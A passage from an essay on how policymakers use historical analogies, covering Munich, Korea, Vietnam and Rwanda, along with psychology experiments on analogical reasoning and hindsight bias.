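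Experience also makes people see things that are not there. Permanent officials in the British Foreign Office recognized how aggressive Germany was sooner than the politicians did, but Jervis doubts that they were better judges of other states in general. Someone who has learned about aggressors whom others recognized too late will seldom miss one, but will more often mistake a cautious state for an aggressor. By 1950 most senior officials in Washington had learned about such aggressors from the 1930s.

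The evidence that an event must come early in adult life is weaker. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994) lists five leaders who invoked Munich: Truman over Korea, the British prime minister Anthony Eden over Suez in 1956, John F. Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis, Johnson over Vietnam and George H. W. Bush in the Gulf War. In September 1938 they were 54, 41, 21, 30 and 14 years old. Munich probably came to mind for all of them because of the size of the war that followed, since their ages varied too widely for youth to be the explanation.

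Jervis's last condition, knowing few other cases, is the only one an official can change. Garfinkle thinks most people understand international politics through one formative adult experience and the most recent event that looks similar, which he calls a very small sample. Policymakers who know more history have more cases to choose from, though the right one may still not come to mind.

### Small states after the world wars

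The best statistical evidence that experience matters concerns whole countries. In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, Reiter (1994) asked why some small powers in the twentieth century allied with a great power in peacetime while others stayed neutral. The usual answer, balance-of-threat theory, is that states seek allies when they face a threatening neighbor. Reiter proposed instead that they repeat what worked in the last world war and abandon what failed. He counted a country's neutrality as a failure if it was invaded. The countries he uses to introduce the puzzle in *Crucible of Beliefs* fit his explanation.

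| Country | Second World War | Policy after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Neutral; Germany invaded | Joined NATO |
| Netherlands | Neutral; Germany invaded | Joined NATO |
| Norway | Neutral; Germany invaded | Joined NATO |
| Sweden | Neutral; no invasion | Stayed neutral |
| Switzerland | Neutral; no invasion | Stayed neutral |
| Ireland | Neutral; no invasion | Stayed neutral |

Across Reiter's full set of cases, a country's experience in the previous world war was a very strong predictor of its choice. The level of threat had only a marginal effect, possibly in the opposite direction to what the theory predicts. Adding seven more terms to a model with only his two measures of learning improved the fit just enough to pass the usual significance test (a statistic of 14.8, where about 14.1 is needed).

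In the most telling case, Sweden watched Germany overrun neutral Norway and Denmark in 1940 but kept its own neutrality, which had worked for it in the past. A government that weighed the experience of every small state would have concluded that neutrality was unlikely to keep it safe. Reiter's theory makes the wrong prediction for Belgium. Belgium allied itself with France after Germany invaded it in 1914, but it broke off the alliance in 1936, mainly for domestic reasons.

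A critic might attribute this pattern more to geography than to memory. Belgium lies on the route between Germany and France, while Ireland is an island behind Britain. Geography helped decide which neutrals Germany invaded, and it also gave those countries better reasons to want allies. Reiter's measures of threat partly account for geography, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A more recent difficulty for his theory is that Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022. They were reacting to a threat and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a war in which neither was fighting.

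### Memory or party?

Surveys can test Jervis's point about youth on far more people. In *Generations and Collective Memories*, Schuman and Scott (1989) asked a national sample of Americans to name the most important national or world events of the past fifty years. People named events from their adolescence and early adulthood especially often. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period* draws on nine American surveys from 1985 to 2010 and on surveys in six other countries. It largely confirms this pattern for recall, but its evidence on attitudes to the two wars with Iraq is mixed.

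A person's generation can influence which past events come to mind but have little effect on policy preferences. In *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war*, Schuman and Rieger (1992) used national surveys from before and during the Gulf War. Generation influenced whether people thought the Second World War or Vietnam was the better comparison, and the choice of comparison was strongly related to support for the war, but generation was only weakly related to support. If, hypothetically, belonging to the Vietnam generation made someone 10 percentage points more likely to choose Vietnam, and choosing Vietnam lowered support for war by 40 points, the generations would differ in their support by only 4 points.

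Gallup polls also show a weak link between memories of past events and support for war. In 1991, 82 percent of Americans under 30 supported the Gulf War, against 71 percent of those 65 and over. If memories of Hitler had driven opinion, the older group, who had lived through the Second World War, should have been more supportive. In 2003 the order reversed, with 66 percent of the youngest and 73 percent of the oldest in favor of invading Iraq. Yet young people in 2003 did not remember Munich or Vietnam any better than young people in 1991 had.

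Schuman and Corning (2006), in *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, compared the influence of memory and politics. In December 2004, when violence in Iraq was in the news almost daily, a polling firm asked 4,068 adults in five states whether the Iraq War was more like the Second World War or more like Vietnam. Sixty percent said Vietnam, 31 percent said the Second World War, and the rest were not sure. Among those who chose one of the two, 84 percent of Democrats picked Vietnam, compared with 41 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of everyone else. The table gives the percentage choosing Vietnam by party and year of birth. People born between 1939 and 1956 were aged 12 to 29 in 1968, the height of the Vietnam War.

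| | Born before 1939 | Born 1939–1956 | Born after 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 43.5 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Independents and others | 79.7 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Democrats | 88.6 | 89.4 | 78.5 |

Schuman and Corning found that people in every party were more likely to choose Vietnam if they had lived through the war, but that party mattered much more. After adjusting for education, sex, race and state, living through the war multiplied the odds of choosing Vietnam by 1.6. Each step from Republican to independent to Democrat multiplied them by 2.9, so a Democrat's odds were about eight times a Republican's. Age at the time of the war made no difference, so people who were 50 in 1968 were about as likely to choose Vietnam as people who were 20. Only about 11 percent of the people the survey firm tried to reach took part, but a second survey in Ohio the next summer gave the same results.

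The survey also tested what Schuman and Corning call recognition, not recall, because it named both wars and asked people to choose. They suggest this is why they found no special effect of youth, since events from early adulthood come to mind unprompted, but anyone who was alive at the time can recognize them. Political preference probably explains most of the gap between the parties. President George W. Bush had compared the war on terror to the Second World War and his critics had compared Iraq to Vietnam, so respondents only had to recognize their own side's analogy.

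Only the surveys that ask people to name events without prompting measure ease of recall, and they don't show how anyone makes a decision. Reiter studies actual decisions about alliances, but his data cannot distinguish a government that remembers its last war too vividly from one that draws sensible conclusions from it. Private papers come closest to showing which events policymakers recall while making a decision. Inboden, a historian, quotes a letter that the elder President Bush, who had flown combat missions in the Second World War, wrote to his children on December 31, 1990, asking how many lives an earlier use of force against Hitler would have saved. On February 25, 1991, as Iraqi troops seemed to be leaving Kuwait, Bush wrote in his diary that he did not want "another Vietnam, a sloppy ending." Party cannot explain why he thought of Munich when deciding whether to fight and of Vietnam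 when deciding how to end the war, because he was a Republican throughout.

### Failures, successes and Rwanda

Munich, Korea and Vietnam were all failures or half-failures. Levy notes that decision-makers always appear to be trying to avoid past failures. According to The Cove, Jervis saw that leaders avoid policies that have recently failed but also reuse successful ones where they do not fit. In 1954 the CIA overthrew the president of Guatemala with a small force of exiles. In 1961 it tried something similar at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, and Fidel Castro's army defeated the exiles in three days. In 2026 Venezuela served as a model for American policy toward Iran.

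Failures may only seem to dominate recall because they leave more evidence. A government that changes course has to explain why, and it cites the disaster it wants to avoid, while one that carries on as before, like Sweden's after 1945, has much less need to mention a precedent. Reiter's results are based on what countries did, not on what their leaders said, and they include learning from both failure and success.

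The American response to the genocide in Rwanda is the most disturbing example of a remembered failure influencing a later decision. On October 3, 1993, American soldiers in Mogadishu, Somalia, tried to capture aides to the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aidid. Somali fighters shot down two helicopters and killed 18 Americans, and television showed a crowd dragging a soldier's body through the streets. President Bill Clinton announced that American troops would leave by March 31, 1994. A week after that deadline, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's army, government and militias began killing the Tutsi minority. They murdered perhaps 800,000 people in about a hundred days.

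Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding about 2,500 United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked for reinforcements. The Clinton administration favored withdrawing the peacekeepers, and on April 21 the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. In May Clinton signed a directive, under discussion since before Mogadishu, that set strict conditions for American support of peacekeeping.

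Somalia met most of Jervis's conditions for an event that comes readily to mind. The officials deciding on Rwanda had managed the intervention themselves, and Americans had died in it only six months earlier. Somalia also resembled Rwanda, since both were African countries with a civil war and a UN force. But the Americans in Mogadishu died while hunting a faction leader, whereas Dallaire, the UN commander in Rwanda, wanted troops to protect civilians from militias who did much of their killing with machetes. Officials could also have recalled an earlier phase of the Somalia intervention. From December 1992, a large American-led force protected food deliveries during a famine with few casualties, which would have suggested that outside troops could save a great many people.

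The United States might have stayed out of Rwanda even without Mogadishu, since it had no important interests there and Congress was hostile to peacekeeping. But it had no important interests in Somalia either when President Bush sent troops there in 1992. Mogadishu was the most obvious change between the two decisions, though the president had changed too. Officials' fears were partly political, since Defense Secretary Les Aspin had lost his job in the aftermath. Like Johnson with "who lost China," they used the remembered event to predict how Congress would react as well as how the war would go.

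Rwanda's extremists seem to have counted on the same memory. In January 1994 an informant told Dallaire that the extremists planned to kill Belgian troops so that Belgium would withdraw. On April 7 Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium pulled out its contingent.

E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* (2024) proposes that lessons urging action generally catch on better than lessons urging restraint, with Munich as the prime example. The lesson of restraint drawn from Somalia was an exception, but it did not last. Susan Rice was 29 and working on peacekeeping at the National Security Council when the killing in Rwanda began. She later said she had sworn to argue for dramatic action if she faced such a crisis again. In March 2011, as ambassador to the United Nations, she pressed for the use of force in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's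 troops were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi.

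## Matching: surface resemblance and causal resemblance

The features that made Rwanda look like Somalia, such as a civil war and a United Nations force, do little to explain why 18 Americans died in Mogadishu. An official who recalls a past case still has to ask which of its similarities to the present affected its outcome.

### Two kinds of likeness

Two situations have a causal resemblance when they are alike in whatever produced the outcome. Psychologists often call this structural similarity. Other likenesses, such as shared names or places, are surface resemblance. American troops saved South Korea after 1950. In 1965, an official could justifiably expect the same result in South Vietnam only if the two wars were alike in whatever had made that result possible.

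| Feature | Korea, 1950 | Vietnam, 1965 | Effect on whether American troops could save the South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing line | 38th parallel | 17th parallel | None, so a surface resemblance |
| American firepower | Far greater than the enemy's | Far greater than the enemy's | Large, so a causal resemblance |
| Enemy's method | A regular army invaded across the line | Mainly guerrillas, many from the South itself | Large, so a causal difference |
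| Ground to defend | A front across a peninsula, with sea on both sides | Long land borders with Laos and Cambodia | Large, so a causal difference |

A similarity can be irrelevant to one prediction and important to another. North Vietnam, like North Korea, borders China. That is a good reason to think China might react if American troops marched north, but no reason to think those troops would defeat guerrillas in the South. Johnson's worry in 1964 that Vietnam would bring in the Chinese, as Korea had, was therefore better founded than the argument that Korea showed the war could be won.

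People also judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member, which Kahneman and Tversky called representativeness. In one of their experiments, people read a sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., who loved order, made corny puns and seemed to have little sympathy for others. Most thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than the humanities or education, although they believed far more students were in the humanities or education.

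Availability is how easily a case comes to mind, while representativeness is how well something seems to fit a class. Availability could explain why Truman thought of the 1930s on his flight to Washington. Representativeness could explain why he then treated an invasion by a Communist dictatorship as typical of aggressors who keep attacking, without asking how many invaders stop after one conquest.

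### The fortress and the tumor

Psychologists have tested whether people use a past case that resembles a new problem only causally. The best-known experiments are in Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). Participants had to work out how a doctor could use rays to destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

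Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumor and the army to the rays. The two problems share the same relations, since both involve a target that only a large force can overcome and surroundings that a large force would wreck.

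The table combines two of the experiments. In the first two rows, participants who had the story could reread it. In the last two, they had memorized it along with two unrelated stories in what looked like a separate memory test.

| What participants had | Number | Gave the converging-rays answer |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Story, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorized stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
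| Three memorized stories, with a hint | 12 | 92% |

The hint was only that one of the earlier stories might help. Almost everyone who got it could find the right story and apply it. Of the 15 people without a hint, 12 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories, and Gick and Holyoak thought perhaps only one had noticed the analogy and used it successfully.

These groups were small, but the pattern has held up. Pedone (2001) describes retrieving and noticing the earlier case as the major obstacles in this line of research. The 20 percent may be too high for ordinary life, because people in an experiment tend to suspect that its parts are connected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Analogies* (1989), two Temple University psychologists found that when people did not know the two problems belonged to the same experiment, virtually nobody noticed the likeness.

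The fortress story also narrowed people's thinking. Among participants who read no story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2 percent of those who had read about the fortress. A good analogy can therefore reduce the number of options someone considers.

People can also carry over bad solutions. In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak described the general's problem without its solution and asked participants to solve it before turning to the tumor. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with only 3 of the other 21. Under the terms of the problem that cannot work, because the tumor and the healthy tissue would still receive the same treatment.

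### What brings a case to mind and what makes it sound

The fortress story has almost no surface resemblance to the tumor problem, which may be why so few people thought of it. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) separated the two kinds of resemblance. In its second experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind.

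In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla with arrows that have no feathers, and he misses. Karla realizes that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Each student then read one of four new versions of the story. Twenty other people rated each match from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well someone who knew the first story could predict what happened in the second.

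| New story | Similar characters | Same causal plot | Students reminded of the original | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eagle survives an attack and gives the hunter feathers, and he promises peace | Yes | Yes | 56% | 4.41 |
| An eagle gives a hunter feathers for a promise of peace, and he later shoots her | Yes | No | 53% | 2.70 |
| A country survives an attack and sells its enemy computers, and the enemy promises peace | No | Yes | 12% | 4.16 |
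| A country sells a neighbor computers for a promise of peace, and the neighbor later attacks | No | No | 9% | 2.58 |

The percentages and ratings are averages over all 20 sets of stories. Similar characters made students about five times as likely to remember the original story but hardly changed the soundness ratings. A shared causal plot raised the ratings by about a point and a half and hardly affected recall. Across the story pairs, the correlation between soundness and recall was almost exactly zero.

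Students had stored the plots when they first read the stories, but a new story with different characters did not bring the old plot to mind. In a fourth experiment, people who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by their causal structure.

The gap in recall between surface and causal resemblance varies across studies. In the first experiment, 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recalled the original story 44 percent of the time when only the plot was similar, and 78 percent of the time when only the characters were. Laura Novick, a psychologist who studied mathematical problem solving, found that both experts and novices often thought first of problems that were only superficially similar, but experts rejected them more quickly. A study by Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh found that both kinds of resemblance helped people recall a case about equally.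 Most participants who read about repairing the filament of a fragile light bulb with several weak lasers then solved the tumor problem without a hint. Both problems involve rays that might damage something delicate.

Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, concluded that surface likeness, such as similar characters and settings, most often seems to be what makes one situation remind people of another. Outside the laboratory this is often useful, because two wars in the same region, fought with the same weapons by armies with the same training, are likely to share some causes too. It becomes a problem when the likenesses that bring a case to mind are unrelated to the causes of its outcome.

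### Irrelevant cues in an invented crisis

Gentner's students only wrote down stories and rated them. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant similarities change the advice people give. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he gave 42 political science undergraduates an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a weaker one, and asked what the United States should do. Some read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version that recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall. These details had no bearing on the choice, but students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful action.

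The two other studies in the article concern football. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college coaches rated invented college players, and both groups gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. Sharing a hometown with a famous player was enough to impress the sportswriters, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both groups judge players for a living, but their experience did not prevent this error.

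The foreign policy experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It divided only forty-two students among several versions of a story, and the students had nothing at stake. No direct replication seems to have appeared, and effects first found in small samples often shrink in larger ones.

The most similar later tests also found small effects, although they stated the historical lessons openly instead of using hidden cues. In two of their four studies, Ghilani and colleagues had participants read either that the Second World War came about partly because of the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919, or that it came about partly because of appeasement at Munich in 1938. Participants then read an invented newspaper article that described the American position in nuclear negotiations with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and estimated how Iran would behave. If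 they reasoned by analogy, those who had read about Versailles should have expected trouble from an uncompromising position, and those who had read about Munich should have expected it from a conciliatory one.

Among 132 students, most of them Belgian, the Versailles group behaved as predicted. On a scale from −100 (Iran uses its nuclear program for weapons) to 100 (Iran uses it for energy), they averaged 7.7 when the American line was soft and −12.1 when it was hard. The Munich group gave similar answers in both cases. Among 392 British adults, both groups were slightly more optimistic about a soft line. Over all four studies, the effect of the analogies was 0.08 standard deviations, which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Among people who knew less about the current situation, it was 0.24, which would move an average participant to about the 59th.

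That difference matters in crises, because officials often know very little in the first hours. On June 25, 1950, Truman had to interpret an invasion less than two days old. But he had briefings, maps and advisers that an online participant lacks, so we can't infer much from either figure about how much an analogy would influence a president.

There is anecdotal evidence that surface likeness misled Truman about Stalin, though in the opposite direction from the comparison with Hitler. At the Potsdam conference in 1945 he remarked that Stalin was "as near like Tom Pendergast as any man I know." Pendergast was the Missouri political boss who had helped him into the Senate. The political scientist Deborah Larson argues that Truman compared the two on superficial grounds and concluded that Stalin, like Pendergast, would keep his word and hold free elections in Eastern Europe. The Los Angeles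 Times, which reported her argument, speculates that the likeness was the way both men pounded their fists on a table. Truman may also have had a better reason, such as thinking that both men bargained hard and then stuck to the bargain, which would have been a causal resemblance if it had been true.

### If Saddam is Hitler

In the first two days of the Gulf War, in January 1991, Spellman and Holyoak studied how people match a historical case to a current one when someone else has suggested the comparison. They asked psychology students in Los Angeles to imagine someone who thought Saddam Hussein was analogous to Hitler, and to write down who or what in the Second World War best matched Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George H. W. Bush.

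Of the 122 students who tried, 15 did not pair Iraq with Germany, 41 left out a counterpart for the United States or Bush, and 39, nearly a third, named none for Bush. Spellman and Holyoak analyzed the 42 who knew enough to give a clear set of answers.

| | United States matched with wartime United States | United States matched with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush matched with Franklin Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
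| Bush matched with Winston Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Thirty-four of the 42 kept leader and country together. The choice also affected other matches. Among students who paired the United States with its wartime self and gave a match for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain. Among those who paired the United States with Britain, none chose Britain for Saudi Arabia and most chose France.

In the two main readings, Bush is either Churchill, whose country stood up to the aggressor early, or Roosevelt, whose country supplied arms to others and entered the war only after Japan had bombed it, but Iraq had not bombed the United States. Someone who accepts that Saddam is Hitler still has to work out which country America is before using the analogy to decide when to fight.

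Spellman and Holyoak explain the results with a computer model called ACME, short for Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine. The model has one unit for each possible pairing, such as "Bush = Churchill," and each unit has an activation, a number showing how strongly the model currently favors that pairing. Three constraints push the numbers up or down:

- Pairings should fit together. If "Iraq attacked Kuwait" matches "Germany attacked Poland," then Iraq should match Germany and Kuwait should match Poland. Each person or country should also have only one counterpart, so rival pairings push each other down.
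- Relations with similar meanings should match, as "attacked" does with "attacked."
- Pairings that the reasoner assumes from the start, here "Saddam = Hitler," get extra support.

The model repeatedly updates every unit with the same formula:

new activation = old activation × (1 − d) + E × (1 − old activation) + I × (old activation + 0.3)

E is the support a unit gets from pairings that fit with it, and I, a negative number, is the opposition from its rivals. The decay rate, d, is 0.005, and activation stays between −0.3 and 1. Suppose "Bush = Churchill" has an activation of 0.2, with support of 0.05 and opposition of −0.03. Its new activation is 0.2 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.03 × 0.5, or 0.224. Because its activation has risen slightly, at the next step it gives a little more support to "United States = Britain," which also supports "Bush = Churchill."

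After a few hundred rounds, one group of mutually supporting pairings dominates. Churchill and Britain appear together in many statements about the war, so their pairings rise together and push down the pairings for Roosevelt and wartime America. If Roosevelt starts with a small advantage, the reverse happens. Spellman and Holyoak compare this to a line drawing of a cube that viewers can see in either of two ways but never as a mixture.

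In a second experiment, 76 other students each read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but different in emphasis. Students who read about Churchill's leadership and the British role mostly matched Bush with Churchill and America with Britain. Those who read about Roosevelt and American supplies mostly chose Roosevelt and wartime America. The other two histories each emphasized one country's leader and the other country's war effort, but 86 percent of the students who read them and gave clear answers still matched Bush and America with a leader and his own country. A speaker can therefore steer an audience between two coherent readings by choosing which true facts to mention, but will find it harder to make people accept a mixture of the two.

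This consistency is an achievement, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports general agreement that people match cases by lining up relations. But consistency doesn't make the analogy right. The instructions told students to assume that Saddam was like Hitler, and both readings are consistent whether or not Saddam planned to conquer other countries after Kuwait.

### Why people do better outside the laboratory

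The psychologist Kevin Dunbar noticed that people seem to use analogies much better in ordinary life than in experiments, and called this the analogical paradox. He had sat in on molecular biologists' meetings and heard them use analogies constantly, usually with good reason. With Isabelle Blanchette, he also collected analogies from newspaper coverage of Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence. Most came from subjects outside politics, such as family life and sport, so the writers could not have chosen them for their surface resemblance to a referendum. Ghilani and colleagues summarize laboratory research with a similar result. People who made up analogies to support a political opinion typically relied on causal relations.

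Dunbar's explanation is that experimenters usually give people a source case and wait to see whether they notice its relevance later, whereas people who make up their own analogies draw on subjects they understand well and think about relations from the start because they have a point to make.

His evidence is only a limited defense of officials. Newspapers print the comparisons writers kept, not the worse ones they thought of first. The biologists almost always compared one organism or gene with another, so their analogies usually had both surface and causal resemblance. A writer looking for an image to support an opinion also has a different task from a president looking for guidance. Comparing a referendum to a divorce can make a causal argument vivid without giving anyone grounds to predict the result.

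The laboratory evidence strongly supports the claim that superficial resemblance influences which cases officials think of, even if they are experts. There is much less support for the claim that they can't tell a superficial match from a causal one when both cases are in front of them. Students with no special training made this distinction well in Gentner's experiments, and so did some of Johnson's advisers. Senator Russell's remark about the South Korean army concerned a cause of the outcome in Korea, and McGeorge Bundy's objection about colonial rule concerned a cause of the French defeat.

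People judge matches much better when they know the subject well. Gentner and colleagues discuss a study by the psychologist Stephen Reed in which people rated how useful one mathematics problem would be for solving another. The raters relied heavily on surface likeness and sometimes preferred a superficially similar problem to one with the same solution, perhaps because they didn't know enough mathematics to recognize the shared solution. Novick's experts did know enough, which helps explain why they rejected bad matches sooner.

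The hawk stories were also much easier to judge than a foreign crisis. Each was a paragraph long and explained why the hunter stopped shooting. In June 1950 nobody at Blair House knew why Stalin had agreed to the invasion, and nobody could be sure whether Hitler would have backed down if Britain and France had resisted him in 1936. The officials had to infer the causes in both cases themselves before they could compare them. Blair and colleagues quote Jervis's view that people usually learn how past events turned out "without careful attention to details of causation." If he is right, an official can match two cases competently and still go wrong because they started from a mistaken account of the past.

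## Reading the past case: how lessons get attached to events

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia with about three million people, most of them German speakers, and threatened to invade. The British and French prime ministers, Neville Chamberlain and Édouard Daladier, met him in Munich and agreed to hand over the region without consulting the Czechoslovaks. Six months later German troops occupied Prague. In September 1939 Hitler attacked Poland, and the Second World War began in Europe.

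Most people conclude from the appeasement of Hitler that giving way to an aggressor invites more aggression, so governments should refuse his first demand. Like Truman's argument in 1950, this lesson depends on the unstated belief that refusal would have stopped Hitler. It also assumes that Britain and France were strong enough to refuse, and that the result would have been better than what happened. Historians dispute all three assumptions.

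### What historians dispute about Munich

Britain's military chiefs advised in March 1938 that Britain and France could not stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. That September, only a handful of British fighter squadrons flew modern aircraft. Chamberlain's defenders say he gained Britain a year to build the planes and radar stations that saved it in 1940. The historian Williamson Murray argued in 1984 that the year helped Germany more. In 1938 Germany's western fortifications were unfinished and its economy was short of raw materials, and in 1939 it took over the Czech army's weapons. Record takes a similar view, that the Czechs could probably have held out with British and French help.

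Historians also disagree about what Hitler wanted. In 1961 A. J. P. Taylor described him as an opportunist who had no timetable and took what other governments offered. Most later historians think Taylor underrated his ambitions, and Gerhard Weinberg argued that Hitler wanted a war against Czechoslovakia in 1938 and felt cheated when Chamberlain gave him the territory without one. Neither account fits the popular lesson well. If Hitler was an opportunist, refusal might have stopped him, but the lesson then applies only to opportunists. If he was determined to fight, concessions did not cause the war, and refusing them would have started it a year earlier, perhaps on better terms.

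Nobody can know what would have happened if Chamberlain had refused Hitler's demands at Munich. Some German officers, including the army's chief of staff, discussed arresting Hitler if he ordered an attack on Czechoslovakia, but historians doubt that they would have done it. Chamberlain's critics wanted an alliance with Stalin. Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, points out the difficulty with this in *Junk History*, a November 2026 essay in the Hoover Institution's online magazine Freedom Frequency. According to Anthony Eden, who had resigned as foreign secretary in February 1938, Chamberlain feared that beating Hitler with Stalin's help would leave Communists occupying the middle of Europe, with no way to get them out. Winston Churchill later made that alliance and won the war, and Soviet troops stayed in Central Europe for more than forty years.

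Kotkin faults Chamberlain for negotiating without rearming fast enough to make a threat credible. But he also thinks "Munich" has become junk history, by which he means history that everyone cites but that has little basis in what happened. He thinks simplified history that sounds correct can do more harm than an obvious fiction. He also worked with the historians Joseph Ledford and Daniel Sargent on the Hoover Institution's *History's Dead-Hand Grip* (2026), a collection of eight essays on the use and misuse of history in statecraft. Its subtitle repeats the title of May's 1973 book. May's best-known charge is that officials pick a past case too quickly. Kotkin adds in his essay that officials and most of their listeners may have the case wrong before it is picked.

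### The same war with the opposite lesson

Another lesson about the origins of the Second World War comes from the peace treaty that the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany at Versailles in 1919. On this account, the treaty's harshness made Germans bitter enough to support Hitler. People cite Munich to warn against conceding too much to a hostile power, and Versailles to warn against demanding too much from one.

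The victors of the First World War may have been both too harsh on Germany in 1919 and too lenient in 1938. These two accounts conflict only when someone turns each into a general rule and applies both to the same country, as commentators did with Iran during the 2015 negotiations over its nuclear program. The history of the 1930s doesn't settle whether Iran in 2015 was more like Germany in 1919 or in 1938.

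The lesson of Versailles also helped produce the Munich agreement. Many British people thought the peace settlement had been unfair to Germans, and the demand that German speakers be allowed to join Germany sounded reasonable to them. They were correcting what they saw as the previous generation's mistake.

### Hindsight bias

Everyone who now argues about 1938 knows that war came in 1939. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), the reprint of a 1975 article, reports the first experiments on it. Students in Israel read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage described brave mountain fighters, British troops suffering from heat and cold, and officers who learned caution only after sharp defeats.

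One group of 20 students read the passage and estimated the chances of four possible endings, including the actual one, a British victory. Four other groups of about the same size read the passage with an extra sentence presenting one of the endings as fact, then made the same estimates from the same information.

| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending had happened |
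|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students in Fischhoff's experiments rated an ending as more likely once they believed it had happened, even when it had not. This held in all 24 comparisons, which used several passages, including ones about a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. The students' probability estimates rose by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

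The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Another class rated each fact in the Gurkha passage from 1 to 7. The fact that the officers learned caution from their defeats averaged 5.8 among students who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. A reader who believed the British had won might have concluded that armies win by learning from early mistakes, while one who believed the Gurkhas had won might have concluded from the same account that armies should stay out of the mountains.

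A person who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare and may reasonably raise his estimate of how likely their victory was. The mistake is to think he would have made the higher estimate without knowing the outcome. Fischhoff told other students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told.

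People misremember their own predictions in the same way. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had students estimate the chances of events on President Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao, and later asked them to recall their estimates. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened (67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months). An official who was in government during a past crisis may therefore misremember how uncertain it looked at the time, even though his memory of it gives his analogy authority.

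Psychologists have since reported the bias in hundreds of papers, on subjects from medical diagnosis to terrorist attacks, but direct replications of the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021), the success, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Both failures come from studies that also examined depressive symptoms. The bias is well established, but the exact figures in Fischhoff's table are not a reliable guide to how much it distorts anyone's view of Munich.

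### How one outcome becomes a rule

On September 26, 1938, Hitler said that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe. This now looks like an obvious lie. At the time, however, he had taken only areas where most people spoke German, which supported the belief that he wanted only to unite German speakers. The occupation of Prague in March 1939 was the first clear evidence against that belief. People who know about Prague give more weight to the signs that pointed to it and forget those that didn't, as Fischhoff's students did with the officers' caution.

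Once the war seems to follow naturally from the concession, people forget the other ways 1938 might have gone. On September 28 Londoners were digging trenches in the parks, and Hitler agreed to the Munich conference only that day. If he had refused, Britain might have gone to war over Czechoslovakia. If it had then lost, politicians today would probably cite 1938 as a warning against fighting unprepared over a distant country, and remember Chamberlain for rushing into war.

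If the autumn of 1938 could be rerun a hundred times, with Britain and France conceding each time, and a general war followed in 60 of the runs, the correct lesson would be that conceding was risky. But only one run actually happened, and war followed. Truman's version of the lesson in 1950, that appeasement leads "ultimately to war," leaves out the 40 runs without a general war. The figure of 60 is invented, and part of the difficulty is that nobody knows the real one.

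An event also has more possible causes than anyone can test. In a later report, *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff notes that with enough candidate causes, a person can always find an explanation that fits. He compares such an explanation to a suit cut so closely to one man in one pose that it won't fit anyone else, or even the same man once he breathes out. The Second World War followed Munich, but also Versailles, the Depression, American isolation and the pact between Hitler and Stalin. Each can supply a lesson that fits the 1930s closely but may not apply to any later event.

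A milder form of the same criticism applies to Kotkin. He writes that Churchill's prediction about Hitler and Chamberlain's about the Communists both came true. Readers who know this will find both men more farsighted than they could have seemed in 1938, when neither could be sure he was right.

### Experts and near misses

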